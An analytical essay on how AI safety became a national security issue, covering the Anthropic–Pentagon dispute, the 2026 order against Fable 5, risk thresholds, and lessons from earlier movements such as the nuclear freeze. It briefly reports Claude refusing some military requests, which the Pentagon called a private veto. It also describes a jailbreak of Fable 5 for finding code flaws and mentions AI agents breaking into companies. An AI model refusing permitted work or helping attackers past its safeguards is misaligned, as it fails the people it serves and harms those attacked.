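In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described securitisation in three steps. First, a speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something people value, such as the state, faces a threat to its existence. Second, an audience accepts the claim. If nobody accepts it, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". Third, because of the threat, people tolerate government measures they would normally reject, such as secrecy or setting aside the usual procedures.

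The theory concerns how people handle a danger, whether or not the danger is real. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, yet governments deal with them through ordinary law. In the 1960 presidential election, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and wanted a larger arsenal, although the United States was ahead. So AI may be dangerous even if officials have securitised it, and proof of the danger would not by itself show that the government needs emergency powers.

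The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI compared AI to nuclear war, which made it easier for others to treat AI as a national security issue. An official could accept the comparison and conclude that his country must build the technology first.

Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can object and officials have to give reasons. But ordinary politics can be slow, as the stalled bills in Congress show.

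### The race argument

The most common security argument about AI in Washington goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever has it a decisive advantage.
2. China will build it whatever the United States does.
3. The world is safer if the United States is ahead.
4. So the United States must go faster.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, dispute that AI is decisive in war. They argue that AI supports decisions and automates tasks but is not itself a weapon, and that its record in war doesn't justify comparing it to nuclear bombs. OpenAI's agents broke into companies by themselves in 2026, which weakens part of this objection. But a tool can be very useful to attackers without deciding a war, and defenders can use the same models to repair their systems.

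The claim that China will build advanced AI anyway can be self-fulfilling if each government speeds up because it expects the other to. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving. Still, Chinese companies already build capable models, so an American halt alone would not stop AI development.

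Whether an American lead is safer depends on the danger. Which government has the most advanced AI matters a great deal if the worry is that one will use it to dominate other countries. But hurrying to stay ahead leaves less time for precautions against the danger that worries Bostrom, that a system will escape human control. Khlaaf and Myers West add that armed forces that rush to adopt commercial models also take on their security flaws, which China could exploit.

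Someone can accept the first three claims without accepting the fourth, because a lead also grows when the rival slows down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is six months ahead and needs nine months to make its next system safe. If it does all the safety work, China overtakes it. But if limits on chip sales delay China by four months, the United States can do all that work and still finish a month ahead.

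This is the main safety argument for export controls on chips, which the United States has applied to China since 2022. Amodei, who supports them, compared a White House-approved sale of AI processors to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to PJ Media's *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice*. That article, a partisan defence of Trump's policy, argues that controls drove Chinese firms to develop their own chips, while sales of less advanced chips keep them dependent on American technology.

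Controls could well slow China now and strengthen its chip industry later, though the article gives no figures and China was subsidising the industry long before 2022. People who expect the most dangerous AI within a few years will therefore value the delay more than people who expect it in twenty years. Nvidia and Anthropic also have commercial interests in the controls, since Nvidia earns money from chip sales to China and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips.

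### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The race argument assumes that AI is safer in American hands, but Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about whether the company or the government should set limits on its use. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for its Claude models allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

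That autumn, the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei gave an engineering reason for the first, saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. His reason for the second concerned civil liberties, as he worried mainly that AI made possible things that existing law had never anticipated.

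On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential. Lin later cited this as evidence against the government.

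Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's terms would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops". Both sides were now invoking safety, Anthropic for people an unreliable AI system might kill and Hegseth for soldiers who might be denied its help.

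The department's conduct suggests that it did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memo calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he told Amodei in an email about a revised contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains how the difference between the laws led to opposite results.

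| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may deny, disrupt or manipulate how a technology works |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Result | The label under this law and the wider ban are unlawful | The Pentagon may remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

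Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had shown that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it.

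The appeals court was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the label, citing "an active military conflict", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

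The Pentagon's practical worry was reasonable, because a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. According to PJ Media, the appeal record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments or intercepted messages about violence. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company built into military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

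But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from somebody else. Lin said the department was free to do that, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Instead, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the department used a rarely invoked statute. Using it was the exceptional measure, in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's terms. The courts were one audience for that measure, and they disagreed on whether to accept it.

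On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

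*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the think tank's brief against the rehearing used Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world against the company. A company that warns its product could be catastrophic gives the state an argument for controlling the company as well as the product.

### The order against Fable 5

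The Commerce Department used that kind of argument on Friday 12 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's new model Fable 5. At least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to The Decoder. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little reason to exaggerate, but the motives of the unnamed companies are harder to judge.

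Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic just after 5 p.m. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter required a government licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use Fable 5 or the related model Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By 10 p.m. the company had shut both models down for everyone.

David Sacks gave the administration's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions another possible worry, that a Chinese group had reportedly gained access to the model.

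In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It understood the jailbreak to consist of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a fair process set out in law.

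The two sides also disagreed about how much time Anthropic had. A senior official described "begging them for hours", while people close to Anthropic described a 90-minute deadline (We Got This Covered, relaying Politico). Both accounts may be true, because The Decoder's timeline shows hours of persuasion and then a formal order with 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, since defenders use the same technique (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But a list of flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so judging the response requires knowing how much Fable 5 added to what other models already offered. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

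Export law also made nationality the basis of the order, even though an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. Such checks might satisfy the law without making the model harder to misuse.

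On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Anthropic had said on 12 June that it already monitored Fable 5 for attacks, so the promise to look for risks may have changed little. The government gained more from having a say in later releases. Altman, whose GPT-5.6 the government also delayed, said he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

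### How safe is safe enough?

Neither Hegseth nor Lutnick said how much risk he would accept, whereas older industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean adopting the vocabulary of safety engineering without those limits.

Khlaaf and Myers West start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 10^-4 deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths per million people, which is about the level of risk that people accept in daily life. His design target was 10^-8. Khlaaf and Myers West quote this as 0.1 deaths per million, but the correct figure is 0.01. In a country of 340 million, the upper limit would mean 34,000 deaths a year and the target about three.

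Starr thought that experts should estimate a risk and that a democratic society should decide whether to tolerate it. Engineers can then turn that decision into a requirement. At the lowest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail up to once in every 10 times it is needed, and at the highest, at most once in every 10,000.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have changed this procedure. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody else has set. Other developers promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. "Red-teaming" used to mean staging an attack to see whether an organisation would detect it and respond. In AI, it often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful, without any particular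 use of the model in mind. A military buyer who hears these familiar terms may think a system has met certain standards when nobody has tested it against them.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capabilities, and that regulators should ultimately set them. But they thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to use directly, so they advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for the time being. Nobody has failure records for a new kind of model comparable to those engineers can collect for a valve.

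Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that a system with an unknown failure rate should not be used in a weapon. That seems right, and it resembles Amodei's reason for refusing to allow autonomous weapons. Their objection is less convincing for a chatbot that millions of people already use, where an imperfect test is better than none.

They also blame fear of extinction for lowering standards, but by Starr's numbers it should raise them. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years is a risk of about 0.1% a year for every person alive, ten times his upper limit. Anyone who takes that estimate seriously should want stricter rules than those for nuclear power. Standards fall only when someone adds that a rival would be more dangerous still, so the race argument is mostly responsible for lowering them.

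### Britain, the summits and China

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. The government also added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, and announced no cuts. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. So the renamed institute set aside some of the concerns in Biden's executive order, such as bias, but kept the original safety concern about losing control of AI. By 2026 it was much larger than CAISI, its renamed American counterpart.

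Whittlestone's advice in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* can be used to judge such changes. She advises people who worry about AI to propose measures that also serve a government's other goals, including national security, as long as they "genuinely" do so. Testing whether models can help with cyberattacks meets this condition, because a security agency and a researcher worried about loss of control can both use the results, but a research programme that had to be misrepresented as crime research would not.

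The international summits moved away from threats. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. Paris held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, where JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," and New Delhi held the AI Impact Summit a year later. The summits' results changed along with their names. At the Seoul meeting in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris meeting's new ventures included a $400 million fund for AI in the public interest, and the Indian organisers prioritised economic development and wider access. The scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned is still published with "safety" in its title.

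In China, the same word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so officials did not need to rename anything. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, developers of public chatbots had to keep at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The dangers covered by *anquan* included discrimination and breaches of privacy, but content that violated "core socialist values" came first. Developers were also told to watch for long-term risks, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves. A Chinese company's safety tests may therefore cover political censorship and loss of control in the same document.

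This makes it harder to negotiate about AI safety, because the two sides can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, their governments used different names for their new talks. The American announcement of 25 September called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed on the term. The next day, the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing also said that it valued Washington's use of the other name. The American name would focus the talks mainly on the most powerful future systems, while the Chinese name leaves room for almost anything to do with AI, including the chips that Washington restricts.

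## How have political movements kept or lost control of their causes?

Washington and Beijing can attach different meanings to the same talks partly because no one controls what "AI safety" means. Earlier movements had similar trouble with words such as "peace". A government can borrow a movement's language, include its leaders in policy discussions or grant some of its demands, and it may do any one of these without the others.

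### Acceptance and gains

The sociologist William Gamson sorted these outcomes in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which studied a sample of 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. The groups ranged from trade unions and opponents of slavery to the pro-Nazi German-American Bund. Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, for example by negotiating with it, and whether those people got the new advantages the group had sought.

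| | The group's supporters gained what it sought | They gained little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Opponents never accepted it | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Most of the groups Gamson studied won both acceptance and gains, or neither. Only five of the 25 groups that won acceptance made no gains, so co-optation was less common than activists often fear. Gamson also found that groups seeking to remove their opponents rarely won, and that groups that split into factions did worse than united ones.

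Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in 1980 and argued that organisation and tactics made little difference. He thought that most groups that did not try to displace their opponents eventually won, and that the timing depended on national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson disagreed and reprinted the criticism with a reply in his 1990 second edition. Later scholars, including Edwin Amenta and Michael Young, objected to judging groups by their own programmes, because a group that asks for little and gets it scores better than one that asks for a lot and gets half. The scores also don't show that a group caused the gains its supporters received.

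AI safety is hard to place in this table because some of its early supporters now run the companies that would normally count as its opponents.

### What the Tennessee Valley Authority gave its allies

Gamson treated co-optation as something that happens to challengers, but a generation earlier the sociologist Philip Selznick had shown that it can also change the institution doing the co-opting. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Roosevelt's government created in 1933 to build dams, control floods and sell cheap electricity in the South.

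The agency's leaders expected local elites to resent it as an intrusion from Washington, so they handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges. The colleges worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which better-off farmers dominated. The agency called this "grass roots" democracy. In return, the colleges and the Farm Bureau defended the agency in Congress, including its fiercely contested sale of public electricity.

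The colleges' supporters became a faction inside the agency. They opposed other federal bodies that were trying to help poor tenant farmers and conserve soil, and they got the agency to drop its policy of keeping a protective strip of public land around its reservoirs. Black farmers and their colleges gained very little from the arrangement. The agency kept its power programme but became more conservative about land and farming than its founders had intended.

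Selznick distinguished between sharing the appearance of power and sharing power itself. An institution gives up little by putting outsiders on a committee that decides nothing. But if the outsiders are strong enough to threaten it, it may have to let them shape its policy, often without admitting this in public. So when an institution hires a critic, we can't conclude much until we know what she could do to it if she left. A movement takes a similar risk when it looks for allies, since a partner strong enough to win its battles is also strong enough to change its aims.

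### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The demand could be summed up in one word, "freeze", and because it applied to both countries, opponents could not fairly call it unilateral disarmament. They argued instead that it would lock in Soviet advantages and that nobody could fully verify a halt in production.

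The nuclear freeze movement was at its strongest in 1982. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze in March, and in June as many as a million people gathered in New York's Central Park. In August a freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives, 204 to 202. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it and rejected it in Arizona.

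President Reagan opposed the freeze and suggested that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement. In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, he said a freeze would make Americans less secure. He also asked whether it would not be better "to save lives than to avenge them", and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This was close to the movement's moral argument that a country should not base its security on a threat to kill millions. But Reagan's remedy was the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against missiles. The government spent about $30 billion on it over the next decade and never built the shield.

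Reagan probably meant what he said in his speech on missile defence. He had been interested in the idea since at least 1979, before the nuclear freeze campaign existed. Frances FitzGerald argued in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000) that the programme also gave his administration an answer to the freeze. His staff could have wanted the speech for that political reason even if he was sincere.

Congress used the movement's language too. In May 1983 the House weakened a non-binding freeze resolution with amendments, then passed it by 278 votes to 149. Later that month, it approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. A member could support both and tell voters that he had backed the freeze.

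### Did the freeze movement lose?

The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians absorbed the nuclear freeze movement by turning its demand to stop the arms race into general support for arms control. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a freeze, and the movement shrank quickly.

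In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), the historian Lawrence Wittner credits the peace movement with pushing Reagan towards arms control. Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, as the campaign was growing, and opened talks on long-range weapons that June. Other writers give more credit to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, to his military build-up, or to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in Moscow in 1985.

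Public pressure can explain the change in Reagan's language and the 1982 talks, both of which came before Gorbachev took power in 1985. But the main treaty came in December 1987, when the movement was much weaker and Gorbachev was making large concessions. So the movement probably did more to get Reagan to negotiate than to produce an agreement.

That treaty also shows that a government can be held to language it borrowed for other reasons. In November 1981, while huge crowds in Europe were protesting new American missiles, Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some officials liked this "zero option" because they expected Moscow to refuse. Gorbachev eventually agreed to a similar bargain, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than the freeze movement had asked for.

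The missile shield, by contrast, prevented an agreement the movement would have celebrated, even though Reagan had justified the shield with the movement's own moral argument. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the shield to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

The nuclear freeze movement comes closest to pre-emption in Gamson's table, since the government never accepted its leaders as negotiating partners but later cut weapons. The table has no category for the missile shield, which the government offered in response to the movement's fear even though its members had not asked for it. A government would be making a similar substitution if it responded to fears of uncontrollable AI by paying for a more powerful "defensive" AI.

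### Does AI safety provoke its own opposition?

The freeze movement began with public meetings, whereas AI safety began with researchers, donors and private conversations with executives. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo argued that this approach creates enemies. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time but was writing in a personal capacity, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its concerns for jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research and model weights private.

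Ngo accepted that nobody can achieve much without some power. But he thought the AI safety community sought it more than most advocacy groups do, because it felt an unusual degree of urgency and responsibility and focused on elites. Outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere effort to gain control from a selfish one, so they tend to resist both. His examples were the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI. He also expected the struggle for power to get harder as AI became more important, since people much better at winning power would join it.

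He recommended informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power, which are less likely to look like a bid for control. He also warned against thinking it is one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Somebody who thinks this way will try to control other people, which will provoke resistance, and will then become more worried and seek still more control.

A later commenter on the post accepted Ngo's facts but thought his advice had proved to be of little use. The commenter argued that American voters are so firmly sorted into two parties that any prominent issue will become partisan unless the electoral system changes. Advocates would therefore have to choose between keeping AI safety obscure and letting it divide the parties, however modestly they behaved.

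Public opinion had not divided in this way by late 2026. The podcaster Rob Wiblin reported in *The Congress that could decide AI* that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Politicians were more divided than voters, and the main frontier AI bills had few Republican sponsors. The September memo against effective altruists fits Ngo's account well, because it targeted a network of donors.

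### The argument over a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 that building an open popular movement would be worse than seeking influence behind closed doors, even though closed-door influence can make people suspicious. Few people will march because of technical arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. These newcomers would have simpler and more popular demands, and could easily take over the movement.

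Leicht thinks AI safety is especially vulnerable to this because its demands have to keep changing. A campaign built on a pause at the level of GPT-4 would be useless today, but supporters often see a change of goal as betrayal. Supporters also can't see whether they are winning, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, could point to the number of deaths when they moved from seat belts to car design and then to speed limits.

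Leicht also feared that organisers would discredit support that already existed. He thought the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws by such a wide margin partly because the opposition looked genuine. If foundations concerned with AI safety had paid to organise that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the callers as hired. He preferred groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which combined its work for young people with work on legislation on sexual-abuse images.

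Leicht explains the attacks on AI safety differently from Ngo, who thinks the community draws them because it gathers power. In another essay, Leicht asked why David Sacks attacked effective altruists more than he attacked populists, who are much more hostile to technology. He argued that attacking populists would have started a fight with powerful Republicans, while there were "no AI safety senators" to offend. On this account, the community draws attacks because it lacks the kind of power that comes from voters. Both explanations can be true of a group that has money and official contacts but little public support.

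Advocates of public pressure also start from how fragile the gains from working behind the scenes have been. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and that the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, said he had learned from climate campaigning not to trust an industry or let it define the problem. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that took part would shape the result.

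To keep others from taking over its cause, PauseAI requires members to support its proposed solutions, but it accepts any reason for worrying about AI. This resembles the nuclear freeze campaign, in which clergy, doctors and arms-control experts who disagreed about a great deal could vote for the same proposal. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks the climate movement's many groups hold together because they agree on limiting warming. She wondered whether people concerned about AI could ever agree on one goal. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence had not agreed on one.

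A movement that talks only about catastrophe can struggle to attract supporters. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In a poll the year before, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit on extinction risk, concluded that campaigners must take "side roads" through concerns about children and data centres. Leicht would reply that people who join over those concerns may never take up extinction risk.

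A movement's most confrontational members, whom researchers call its "radical flank", can help moderates by drawing attention to an issue or harm them by association. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Rogers's organisation found that Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades had helped more moderate campaigners for home insulation. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as separate, which he thinks unlikely when the same donors support both.

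Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of British abolitionists, who combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support. Their committee formed in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later. Slavery itself took about three more decades to end, and many people at PauseAI think they have much less time than the abolitionists did.

### AI and data centres in the 2026 midterms

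By the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, a popular backlash against AI had formed around data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, so advocates no longer had to decide whether to create one. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that in November voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of them bans or restrictions, and that opponents of the centres won all but two.

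Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

People who want strong AI laws often cite an NBC News exit poll that asked voters how much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% called them "crucial" and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Reason says the question was about "AI data centers", while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says it was about "AI and data centers". Neither version mentions catastrophic risk, so a voter worried about her electricity bill and a voter worried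 about extinction could have given the same answer.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Voters before the election | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll | Voters | Importance of data centres to their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| NBC News exit poll | Voters | A new data centre in their community | 76% opposed |
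| CNN Voter Poll | People who voted Democratic for the House | A data centre in their community | 88% opposed |
| CNN Voter Poll | People who voted Democratic for the House | AI's effect on society | 65% said it would mostly hurt |

The 3% and 56% figures are compatible because the October question allowed only one answer, while the exit poll let voters call many issues important. Wiblin's guess that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash seems reasonable.

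In the CNN figures reported in Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, 88% of these Democratic voters opposed a local data centre and 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society. At least 23% therefore opposed a data centre without thinking AI would mostly hurt society. Some of the 65% will have been thinking of jobs or schools. Roughly half of the voters did not think either party could handle AI better than the other, so they had not clearly endorsed anyone's plan for it.

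Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that data centres "represent a fear and an angst" about losing jobs to AI and paying more for energy. He may well be right, but his group benefits if votes against data centres are seen as votes against AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, wrote that voters cared mainly about electricity prices. It also reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, and suggested that this was because candidates of both parties had turned against the centres, leaving Democrats with little to distinguish them. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue.

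In Texas the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, tried to take the issue from his opponents. He had called the state the future "epicenter of AI development", but during 2026 he announced a halt to new data-centre permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium of her own and won the election. Abbott's attempt failed, although the Democrats won by so much that he might have lost anyway.

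### Did the alliance help?

For people worried about catastrophe, the best result of the alliance was the election of candidates who had combined the two causes. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, held a rally in front of the site where OpenAI and Oracle were building a data centre. He also proposed an independent safety agency and a ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that design more capable successors. He won, as did William Lawrence, who built his campaign for a Michigan House seat on opposition to local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

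By early December, there was little sign that the alliance had weakened anyone's demands. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act added audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarised. Two Democrats and a Republican launched a House caucus on AI safety, which had more than two dozen members by the start of the month. Wiblin thinks that the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of extinction, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The data centre issue helped to elect sympathetic members, but the incidents gave them a reason to act on catastrophic risk in particular.

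The alliance is vulnerable because Congress could satisfy one partner without the other. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. A House bill would make the centres pay for all the energy and infrastructure they need. If such laws worked, many voters would have nothing left to complain about, while the companies could keep training the same models with the same safeguards. A local ban may do even less, since the company can build in the next county. Wiblin, who wants a slower race, saw no supermajority in Congress for rules strong enough to slow it.

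Selznick's study suggests a further risk, that campaigners against catastrophe may come to spend their time on voters' concerns about water and electricity. They are the smaller partner and will want to keep the voters who helped elect their allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority came to serve the Farm Bureau's view of farming in a similar way.

Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the campaigners' slogan after the next serious incident because it is easy to explain. "Freeze" was also easy to explain, and although experts argued about how to verify a freeze, everyone knew what a missile was. Superintelligence has no agreed definition. The ban that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September relies on several criteria, including whether a system can speed up AI research and whether it can keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The people who write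 the final criteria will therefore decide which models are banned.

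## What happens to reforms once organisations adopt them?

After a law passes, the organisations it covers still have to decide what it requires of them day to day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for American employers to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion and sex. But as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, the Act did not clearly define "discrimination", so employers largely decided for themselves what counted as compliance.

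### Compliance as employers defined it

In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), the sociologist Lauren Edelman tracked the personnel practices of 52 organisations over time. She found that civil rights law had made arbitrary treatment of staff look illegitimate, which encouraged employers to adopt formal procedures. Many also wrote anti-discrimination policies and opened equal opportunity offices, although no civil rights statute explicitly required either.

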